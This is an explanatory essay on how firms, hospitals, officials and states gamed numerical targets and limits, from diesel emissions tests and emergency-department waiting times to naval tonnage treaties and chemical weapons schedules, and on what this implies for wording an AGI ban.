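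In July 2026 the High Court in London took a much narrower view, in a case that about 1.6 million car owners had brought against a range of manufacturers. The owners did not allege that any of the cars contained the device at the centre of the Volkswagen scandal. They argued that the controls had to work almost exactly as well outside the test as in it, at any temperature from −15 to 40°C. Cockerill observed that this would make all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars illegal. She also criticised some manufacturers' arguments for coming close to letting them do as they liked so long as the car passed the test.

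The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a summary of the judgment, states that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and be intended to make the controls work better during it. Proof that the controls worked less well elsewhere was not enough. Both sides also accepted that these cars did not have to meet the test limits outside the test, so the 80-milligram limit legally applied only to one laboratory result, though most people would have taken it for a limit on pollution.

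The judge rejected most of the allegations. The owners' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), reported that she found prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample cars, one made by Mercedes and two by Peugeot-Citroën. Under a wider definition she would have found more, including some from each of the main defendants, but most of the allegations would still have failed. On 8 October she refused the owners permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), and their lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly. For now, a thermal window that is illegal in France may be lawful in England.

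Even a successful claim might bring little compensation. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has argued it owes its customers nothing because they suffered no loss. The case does not concern injuries to the people who breathed the exhaust, a much larger group.

### The road test and its results

The European Commission had begun developing a road test before the scandal, and the scandal sped up the legislation. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as a revised laboratory test. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway sections in real traffic while portable equipment measures the exhaust. Average NOx emissions must stay below the limit over both the whole trip and the urban part. Traffic and weather vary, so engineers cannot tune a car to a known sequence of speeds.

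The road limit started well above the laboratory one. The Commission first proposed 128 milligrams per kilometre, but the final rules allowed 168, or 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The official reason for the allowance was that road tests and portable equipment are less precise. Some researchers argued that the higher figure had weakened the reform. The EU later reduced the allowance to 1.43 times the laboratory limit and, in September 2023, to 1.1 times, or 88 milligrams. Even the first road limit was well below what earlier Euro 6 diesels actually emitted, which the European Court of Auditors put at about 450 milligrams on average.

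The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road since 2015. In its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), all of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new process met their NOx limits for road driving. Most of the earlier diesels had emitted far more, in some cases several grams per kilometre. The improvement came from better exhaust-cleaning equipment, which manufacturers now had to keep working in all the conditions the rules covered.

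The test still excludes temperatures below −7°C and aggressive driving, and the centre's finding applies only to driving within the permitted range. The European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might tune cars to that range and leave emissions high outside it. Authorities can check for this by testing cars in other conditions. Since 2016 manufacturers have also had to declare any strategy that changes how the emission controls work, so failing to declare one is itself a breach. Independent organisations may also run their own tests if they can afford them.

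### The gap in carbon dioxide figures

Carmakers also made official carbon dioxide figures look better than results on the road, long before the EU fixed the NOx test. Carbon dioxide emissions rise in proportion to the fuel a car burns, and the EU measured them on the same laboratory cycle as NOx. Manufacturers could lower the result without special software, and some did so by adjusting the brakes, choosing favourable tyres or disconnecting equipment such as the alternator, which normally takes power from the engine.

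The European Court of Auditors cites ICCT estimates comparing cars' official emissions with their emissions on the road. The official average for new cars in the EU fell 31 per cent between 2001 and 2016, from 170 grams per kilometre to 118. The estimated average on the road fell only 9 per cent, from 182 grams to 165. By these estimates, cars emitted 7 per cent more than their official figures in 2001 and 40 per cent more in 2016. The estimates rely on Spritmonitor.de, a website where drivers record their fuel use, and these drivers may not be typical. That could explain a steady gap, but it is less likely to explain a growing one.

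Most of the growth came after 2008, when the gap was about 16 per cent. The EU adopted binding carbon dioxide targets for carmakers in 2009, so the timing is consistent with manufacturers responding to those targets, but not with them moving on to carbon dioxide once cheating on NOx became harder. Cutting NOx can also increase carbon dioxide emissions, since recirculating more exhaust lowers NOx but tends to burn more fuel. In the London case, some manufacturers argued that it made no sense to cut NOx if doing so meant emitting more carbon dioxide.

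The ICCT's series ends before the new laboratory cycle began in 2017, so it does not show whether that cycle closed the gap. In a 2018 study, the Joint Research Centre predicted that the gap would narrow considerably. But the change gave manufacturers a reason to declare higher values. The Commission had proposed targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, so a higher starting point would make the targets easier to meet. The Commission examined 114 vehicles and found that manufacturers declared values averaging 4.5 per cent above those measured in the test, and as much as 15 per cent above. It decided to use the measured values for the starting point instead. The EU also required new models to carry devices that record their actual fuel use.

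### Why the test could be repaired

Regulators could fix the NOx test because the pollution itself was easy to measure. The gas leaves through the exhaust pipe, and the measuring equipment fits in an ordinary car. Testers could therefore find out that a car was polluting without relying on the manufacturer's account of its software.

The cars could also be retested. For the London trial, experts reinstalled the original software in sample cars built between 2012 and 2017 and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. Because manufacturers regularly replace their models, a better test could improve each new generation.

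Repairs to cars already on the road were much less successful. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million, but the limited evidence suggests that this had little effect on NOx. About 53 million diesel cars of the older types were sold in Europe between 2009 and 2019, and Meyer and colleagues found that most were still in use in 2023. The same paper cites an estimate linking exhaust from diesel vehicles to 35,400 premature deaths in Europe in 2015, although this includes lorries and emissions within the legal limits. A later test could not undo that harm, but because each car added only a little to the total, a road test introduced six years after the Commission's scientists first reported the gap could still prevent much of the pollution that new cars would have caused.

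## Can a target be gamed and still do good?

English hospitals gamed a limit on waiting times in emergency departments, but the limit probably still saved thousands of lives a year. Because gaming makes a target's own figures partly false, judging whether the target failed requires independent evidence and a comparison with what would have happened without it. By that standard, the European diesel limits did some good. Newer cars polluted less on the road than older ones, although they still polluted far more there than in the test. Studies of air pollution, accident deaths and bank lending found less encouraging results.

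### The four-hour limit in English emergency departments

From 2004, every public hospital in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of its emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 per cent in 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. It also reports that in 2011/12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

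Lean Blog's *NHS 4-Hour ER Targets* (2008), a post on a management blog, relays BBC reports that some hospitals got around the four-hour limit by admitting patients to a ward after 3 hours and 58 minutes, whether or not they needed a bed. Some kept ambulances waiting outside so that the patients in them had not officially arrived. The post also reports that the share of patients waiting more than four hours fell from about 23 per cent to 5 per cent within two years, but there are no systematic waiting-time data from before 2004 to check this against.

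Gruber and colleagues examined 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Departures bunched heavily just before the four-hour mark, but records from a large American hospital showed no such pattern. Staff could have produced the spike by recording false times. Frequent falsification would have made some final digits more common than others, but a test of the digits suggested that fewer than 1 per cent of times were wrong. In addition, 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, though a little more falsification would have closed the gap.

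They estimated the target's effect on waiting with much the same curve-fitting method that Ito and Sallee used for Japanese cars, applied to patients who left between 180 and 400 minutes after arrival. These patients left 21 minutes earlier on average because of the target. Those whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four hours left 59 minutes earlier.

The effect on deaths is harder to estimate, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that 70 per cent of the patients who left in the last hour before the limit would have left then anyway, and that 2.5 per cent of such patients die within 30 days. The other 30 per cent would have stayed past four hours, and 3.5 per cent of patients like them die within 30 days. The expected death rate for the whole group is 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 3.5, or 2.8 per cent. If only 2.4 per cent die,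 the target has reduced the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

The real estimate was also a fall of 0.4 percentage points in deaths within 30 days, or 14 per cent of expected deaths. After a year the reduction was about 3 per cent of expected deaths, mainly because many more patients had died of all causes by then. Gruber and colleagues calculate that in 2012/13 about 17,800 patients survived at least 30 days who would otherwise have died.

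This calculation assumes that the patients doctors hurried through were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours. If doctors had picked the healthiest, the death rate would have looked better even if the target saved no one. But the hurried patients were about as old as expected and about as likely to have come by ambulance. They had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

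Hospitals also gamed the target. It raised the probability of admission by 4.6 percentage points, but the extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital. Many were apparently made just to stop the clock. The government still paid hospitals for each admission, and inpatient spending rose by about 5 per cent.

The target seems to have saved lives through faster treatment rather than extra admissions. Waits and death rates both fell most for patients with the most dangerous conditions, although their admissions rose no more than those of other patients. When wards were full, hospitals made fewer extra admissions but cut waits about as much as usual, and the effect on deaths hardly changed. Deaths from strokes and several heart and lung diseases fell, while deaths from cancer, where an hour rarely matters, did not. An observational study described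 in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* also linked longer waits to more deaths, with one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. Sicker patients may also wait longer, so that figure alone is weak evidence that the waits caused the deaths.

In the hospital records, however, the clock starts when a patient enters the department, so this analysis would miss harm to someone waiting in a parked ambulance. Staff also made some new arrivals wait longer while they dealt with patients close to the four-hour target. The estimate covers only the short-term effect of the deadline, with staffing and computer systems held constant, and comes from a period when hospitals were near the target. The Strategy Unit's *Waiting Times and Attendance Durations at English Accident and Emergency Departments* (2019) reports that performance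 had since worsened.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties meet national limits on fine particles in the air. A county that fails faces stricter permits and inspections, and can lose federal highway money if it keeps failing. Running a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the agency let many sites run only every sixth day, on dates it published in advance.

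*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that were monitored once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been good. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a monitor closed. The monitoring schedule is the best explanation, since nothing else is likely to follow a six-day cycle.

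Local governments seem to have helped reduce pollution on monitored days. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less on days when a monitor was running. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in areas with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can presumably choose when to increase production.

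The evidence from closed monitors suggests that polluters cut pollution on monitored days without moving it to other days, so the air became slightly cleaner. But a cut of 1.6 per cent on one day in six lowers average pollution by less than 0.3 per cent, while the monitor records the full 1.6. This overstatement matters most near the limit, where it can spare a county the controls that would have cleaned its air every day.

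The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found larger gaps in later data, using pollution estimates for 2014 to 2020 based partly on satellite data. Pollution was about 9 per cent higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, and 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were off. The result for one-day-in-six monitors was inconclusive. Daily monitors stop only for reasons such as faults and maintenance, so their gap may instead mean that local agencies schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The auditors found no proof of this at any site. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a statistical test for shutdowns timed this way.

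The audit identified 173 sites where the air was worse when the monitor was off. Correcting for this difference would move 31 of them from meeting the particle limit to exceeding it. The auditors excluded sites where the air was better when the monitor was off, so 31 is not a net figure. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings. But it had stopped publishing the monitoring schedule in December 2024, and it agreed to start screening for suspicious sites.

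### Accident deaths in China

In 2004 China's central government began setting "death ceilings", yearly limits on accidental deaths, after a series of increasingly severe accidents in mines, chemical plants and other workplaces. Officials could miss promotion if their province exceeded a ceiling. According to The New York Times' *Grading Teachers by the Test*, the national goal was to cut deaths by 2.5 per cent a year, and 20 of the 31 provinces adopted a policy of "no safety, no promotion". By 2012 recorded deaths had almost halved.

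Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. In every category, far fewer reports fell just above the ceiling than just below it. Officials can hardly control the exact number of people who die in a mine, even if they can make it safer, so the gap suggests that they adjusted the reports. But some of the gap could be real, because a province near its ceiling in December might close its mines until January, which would save lives.

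It is uncertain whether workplaces became safer overall. Eight years of 2.5 per cent cuts would have lowered deaths by about 18 per cent, so the recorded fall was far larger than the goal required. Fisman and Wang also found larger declines in provinces that gave municipal officials their own safety incentives. Those incentives may have led to better inspections, but they also gave more people a reason to leave deaths out of the records. Separating the two effects would require a count by someone with no stake in whether the ceiling was met.

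### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Regulators require a minimum amount, and since 2007 German banks have been able to calculate part of it with their own statistical models. The lower a bank's estimate of the risk on a loan, the less capital it needs. The reform was supposed to make the financial system more stable by matching capital more closely to risk.

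*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) tested this with records of individual loans. Banks adopted the new method in stages, so loans made under it could be compared with loans under the older, simpler rules. The banks' models underestimated the default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new method also had higher default and loss rates than those under the older rules. The reform reduced the capital that large banks needed, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the older rules.

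In a 2021 version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so. Honest modelling errors could explain a gap between predicted and actual defaults, but they would not easily explain this pattern. The reform increased the risk that it was meant to control. However, the study compared the reform with a simpler capital rule, so it does not suggest that banks would be safer with no rule at all.

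### The arguments for and against targets

The best argument for targets is that people can make worse decisions without them. Emergency doctors already wanted their patients to live, yet a crude deadline apparently improved on their decisions. Gruber and colleagues suggest that doctors may not bear the full consequences of a patient's wait, or may not know how much speed matters for some conditions. They estimate that each extra year of life cost about $43,000 if the benefit lasted only one year, slightly above the British benchmark range of $28,000 to $42,000. Abolishing the target because of the placeholder admissions would have saved that money, but more patients would have died.

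Waiting times elsewhere in the health service also improved. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a page from the London School of Economics (LSE), quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily" under a policy nicknamed "targets and terror". The page promotes LSE's own research, by Gwyn Bevan, so it is not a neutral source.

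Bevan also co-wrote the strongest case against targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) argues that government by targets assumes that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* points out that little of health care has a good measure. Waiting times have one, but death rates are a rougher guide that can raise false alarms or miss real problems, and there are no usable data on the clinical quality of much of health care. Once reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether the success is real or gamed.

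The mortality estimate partly answers this objection, because the four-hour rule did not reward hospitals for keeping patients alive. But that evidence came more than a decade after the target began. Until then, a minister looking at the spike before four hours could not have known whether hospitals were treating patients faster or only recording shorter waits.

### When a gamed target still helps

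A target is more likely to help if the easiest way to meet it is also a real improvement. In English hospitals, software tracked each patient's time and staff monitored it, so a false entry was harder to make. Hospitals cut waits mostly by starting treatment sooner and finishing it faster, with each accounting for nearly half the reduction. For an American factory, slowing production every sixth day was presumably cheaper than buying new filters. It was far easier for a Chinese official to leave a death out of a report than to prevent it, and for a German bank to lower an estimate in a model than to hold more capital. Before passing a rule, lawmakers can ask what a firm that cared only about the measure would do first.

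It also helps if somebody other than the regulated party measures the outcome. The hospital study took its data on deaths from national mortality records, which emergency departments do not control. But independent data alone do not prevent gaming. Satellites recorded the gap in American air pollution for years while only the official monitors' readings determined whether a county had passed. Someone has to compare the independent figures with the official ones and be able to change the penalty.

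The third condition is that people can make up later for what the target missed. A hospital that fails some patients this week can still treat others faster next week, and its failures do not undo the lives it has already saved. A county that wrongly passed can install pollution controls once the error is found, although its residents have already breathed the dirtier air. A shortfall in bank capital is harder to correct, because it may stay hidden until many borrowers default together, which is when a bank will find it hardest to raise more. An improvement in the average gives even less protection where a single breach can cause the whole harm.

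## Do arms control agreements show that precise limits hold?

Precise arms limits have held for years at a time, usually when inspectors could count the weapons and both sides still wanted the agreement. Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, gives more of the credit to exact wording. She argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning precursors, which are the materials, activities or capabilities that a catastrophe requires and that a law can ban in advance. Her examples are zero-yield nuclear tests, 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. She wants equally exact thresholds for AI. But none of the four examples is a numerical prohibition in a treaty in force.

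### The four figures in their original documents

The zero-yield limit comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, though the treaty gives no figure for yield (the energy an explosion releases). Its first article, as ThePrint quotes it, prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Negotiators considered allowing very small explosions but dropped the idea, so most governments read "any" to mean that no nuclear yield is allowed.

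The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

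Even so, governments have almost stopped nuclear testing. They carried out more than 2,000 tests in the half-century before the treaty and fewer than a dozen since. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that the main nuclear powers observe voluntary moratoria. It adds that a network of over 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests, but that on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. The stations might miss a very small explosion, so a limit of zero is hard to check even though it is easy to state. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, reports that a senior Russian diplomat thought it "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing.

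The plutonium and uranium figures are planning numbers for inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bans all members from making or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, except the five that had tested one before 1967. It sets no minimum quantity of material. The 8 and 25 kilograms appear in a glossary with "no legal status" published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects nuclear sites. The glossary calls these amounts significant quantities, meaning roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out the possibility of a bomb. A state bound by the ban would break it by diverting 7 kilograms of plutonium to a weapons programme, even though that is below the 8-kilogram figure.

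The uranium figure also refers to 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons, not 25 kilograms of total uranium. At 20 per cent enrichment, the lowest level that counts as highly enriched, this means 125 kilograms of uranium. Below 20 per cent, the significant quantity rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Research reactors commonly use fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, just below the limit. This bunching is useful because many of them used to run on fuel enriched to about 90 per cent.

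Inspectors use the figures to decide how often to visit. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components, from days for pure metal to months for spent fuel, and tries to detect the loss of one significant quantity within that time. It also looks for small diversions that add up to that amount. The IAEA glossary lists ways of hiding a theft, including using dummy fuel and borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave.

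Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy sets its own figure at 4 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, Moore writes, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small. The IAEA's figure therefore depends partly on what governments will pay for. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the IAEA's figures by a factor of about eight.

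The missile figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which now has 35 member countries. It is an "informal political understanding" with no legally binding obligations and no system of verification. It covers exports, so members may build large missiles for themselves. Under its guidelines, governments apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, but each government decides for itself. The guidelines completely prohibit only the export of factories and equipment for producing such missiles.

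Part of Hernandez's argument still holds after these corrections. Nuclear law acts before the harm, since it forbids states to make a bomb and has inspectors account for the material long before anyone could use it. But its prohibitions are broad, and the exact numbers appear in an inspection schedule and an export guideline. Nuclear law is therefore weak evidence that a ban needs a numerical threshold. It supports combining a broad ban with numbers that officials use to decide where to look.

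### Warships at the 10,000-ton limit

The naval treaties between the world wars set binding numerical limits, and navies built up to them. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 let Germany replace its old battleships with armoured ships of at most 10,000 tons. The Allies expected slow vessels for coastal defence, but German designers saved weight with welding and diesel engines, and from 1929 the navy built three ships that each carried six 11-inch guns. These "pocket battleships" were faster than most battleships and far better armed than any cruiser.

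The design was avoidance, but Germany also evaded the limit. It declared the first ship, the Deutschland, at 10,000 tons, but the ship displaced about 10,600. Its two sister ships were heavier.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, without limiting how many a navy could have. Few existing cruisers were that large. Within a few years all five signatories were building ships to both limits, and the maximum became the normal size. The treaty measured ships by standard displacement, which left out fuel, and it did not provide for inspections. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, although they displaced about 11,500. The British got a close look at one only because it needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

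Some navies stayed further below the treaty's limit than they needed to. The first American cruisers built under the treaty came out about 900 tons below the limit because their designers had been so careful not to exceed it.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed one gap by limiting the total tonnage of British, American and Japanese cruisers, with separate limits for those with guns above 6.1 inches and those with smaller guns. Japan had no room left for more ships with large guns, so it built the Mogami class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, on mountings that could later take 8-inch guns. It installed the larger guns after leaving the treaty system. Japan had also declared these ships at 8,500 tons, but they displaced about 11,000.

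The same treaty exempted most warships of up to 600 tons. Japan armed torpedo boats of about that size so heavily that one, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934, killing about 100 of its crew. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was an extremal failure, because designers had pushed weight savings beyond the range in which such ships were known to be stable.

Even so, the naval limits restrained the countries that signed them, and cheating did much less damage than the end of the treaties did. The Washington signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships and built very few new ones for more than a decade. The cruisers in these examples exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by 15 per cent at most. Once Japan was free of the treaties, it laid down the battleship Yamato at over 60,000 tons, compared with the Washington limit of 35,000.

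### Missiles advertised just under 300 kilometres

Manufacturers of missiles for export also keep close to the published figures. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, officials assumed that a first-generation nuclear warhead would weigh at least 500 kilograms and that a strategic strike would need a range of at least 300 kilometres. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile with a payload of 480 kilograms and a range of 280 kilometres, just under both figures. The Russian army's version has a stated range of about 500 kilometres.

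India and Russia advertised a range of 290 kilometres for BrahMos, the cruise missile they developed jointly. Its warhead is much lighter than 500 kilograms, but the MTCR also asks members to license any complete missile that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever its payload. India joined the regime in 2016 and within a year had tested a version with a range of over 400 kilometres. The timing suggests that the 290-kilometre figure reflected the export rules more than the missile's engineering limits.

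| Weapon | Limit | Declared value | True value, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland (Germany) | 10,000 tons | 10,000 tons | About 10,600 tons |
| Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 tons | 10,000 tons | About 11,500 tons |
| Mogami class (Japan) | 10,000 tons each, within a national total | 8,500 tons | About 11,000 tons |
| M-11 missile (China) | 500 kg carried 300 km | 800 kg carried 280 km | Over 300 km with 500 kg, in the US view |
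| Iskander-E missile (Russia) | 500 kg carried 300 km | 480 kg carried 280 km | Not publicly known |
| BrahMos missile (India and Russia) | 300 km | 290 km | Not publicly known for the original version |

A missile's range is less definite than a ship's weight, because the same missile flies further with a lighter load. In the early 1990s China supplied Pakistan with M-11 missiles, which it said could carry 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres. American officials replied that an M-11 with a 500-kilogram load would fly more than 300 kilometres, and the United States imposed sanctions. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", what they could do with any combination of load and range, so a supplier no longer gained by quoting the range for a heavier load.

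Governments that supported the limits also changed them when it suited them. In 1979 South Korea promised the United States to keep the range of its missiles under 180 kilometres. The Arms Control Association records that the United States raised the limit to 300 kilometres in 2001 and to 800 in 2012, enough to reach all of North Korea. The two governments abolished it in 2021. In 2020 the United States decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive items. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that it did so partly to sell more of them.

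The regime seems to have stopped some programmes. The Arms Control Association writes that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint ballistic missile, and that Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or space-rocket projects. Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan later deployed missiles with ranges over 1,000 kilometres. All four had some foreign help, and North Korea became a major exporter. Countries that depended on members for parts, or valued good relations with them, were easier to stop than countries with other suppliers.

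### Banning weapons by their purpose

The missile regime's numbers became less useful when its members widened its aim. From 1993 it also covered missiles for delivering chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than nuclear warheads. Members therefore agreed to refuse by default to export missiles of any size that they judged to be intended for weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 they added controls on unlisted parts and equipment that might be meant for such missiles. The Arms Control Association calls the new judgement more difficult and subjective than the old one. But a purpose clause bans things according to what they are for, so it still applies to a missile with a range of 299 kilometres, just under the regime's threshold.

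The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines its ban entirely by purpose, with no list of germs or quantities. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. Better wording would not have helped, because the programme was plainly illegal and the problem was proving that it existed.

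Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and amount fit that purpose. Separate lists, called schedules, name the chemicals that governments must report and that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely check. Like the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium, the schedules guide inspections but do not limit the ban, which also covers unlisted toxic chemicals.

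From the 1970s, Soviet chemists secretly developed a new group of nerve agents, later called Novichok, partly to escape the controls that diplomats were then negotiating. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed it in 1992. The convention's schedules did not list the new agents. If the convention had banned only the listed chemicals, a country could have stockpiled these agents legally, but the purpose clause made that illegal.

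The absence of Novichok agents from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules still mattered, because inspectors had no routine reason to look for them. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury, and a local woman later died. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In November 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to the strictest schedule, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect.

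The new entries applied from June 2020. That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that the OPCW found to be similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. The purpose clause still banned its use. The same clause covers chlorine, which no schedule lists because industry needs it in enormous amounts. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018.

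By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes, under inspection. This is a much better record than that of the Biological Weapons Convention, whose ban is at least as broad. The main difference is that only the chemical convention has inspectors. However, inspectors can confirm only what governments declare or what they find themselves, and the chemical attacks in Salisbury and Syria came after Russia and Syria had joined.

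### Inspection, scarcity and force

A commenter on Hernandez's post doubts that wording has much to do with nuclear restraint. The commenter writes that governments often enforce the limits on fissile material with crippling sanctions or military strikes on enrichment plants, and that this "isn’t usually a question settled by who has the most clever lawyers". The commenter also believes that many university engineering departments could design a basic bomb, but that a rogue group would struggle to obtain the material without a superpower noticing.

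Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined in useful amounts. A state has to build reactors or enrichment plants to make them, and these are expensive and hard to hide completely. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on a small number of sites. They have much less to find when a cruiser is a thousand tons over its limit or a state keeps a vial of nerve agent.

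Inspectors can still look in the wrong places. Before 1991 they concentrated on the sites that governments declared, and Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The extent of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The IAEA traces its later reforms to such discoveries of undeclared material. Since 1997 states have been able to accept a protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, letting them check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

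The treaty has one exception that a numerical limit could not close. A state may take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion. It must tell the agency and agree on arrangements, but while the material is out of safeguards, inspectors lose their usual means of checking where it is.

States have also used force against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The 2025 strikes destroyed equipment, but Iran responded by restricting inspections, and in the following months the International Atomic Energy Agency could not verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

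Iran's earlier history is better evidence for precise limits than the commenter allows. An agreement in 2015 limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to both limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in July 2019 Iran openly exceeded both. The agency confirmed each breach within days. The limits did not keep Iran in compliance after the United States left, but they gave other governments an early warning that nobody could dispute. If Iran had only promised to keep its programme peaceful, those governments would have been left arguing about its intentions.

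There were similar warnings about North Korea, but it still built a bomb. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Sanctions did not stop it, and an attack would have risked a war near Seoul.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 by the 1970s, so the weapons have spread much more slowly than he feared. Nobody knows how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread, since many countries also had American protection, little money for a bomb or little desire for one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so it never bound them.

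Hernandez had already told the commenter that political support is not enough, because companies will tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever text the leaders sign. This argument is stronger for companies than for states, because a company can win in court on a definition, as most of the carmakers did in London, while North Korea gained little from legal argument. A treaty that governments apply to firms through national law needs both wording that survives a lawsuit and the means to make other governments comply.

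New START, which Hernandez does not mention, is the clearest support for exact numbers. The treaty, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that it also allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total, and up to 18 inspections a year. In their last exchange of figures, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads and the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Both were at or just below a limit, like a French firm with 49 employees, but each had agreed to let the other check its compliance.

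Even this treaty used a proxy, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead although a bomber can carry many more. The two governments accepted the error because inspectors could count bombers more easily than the bombs stored for them.

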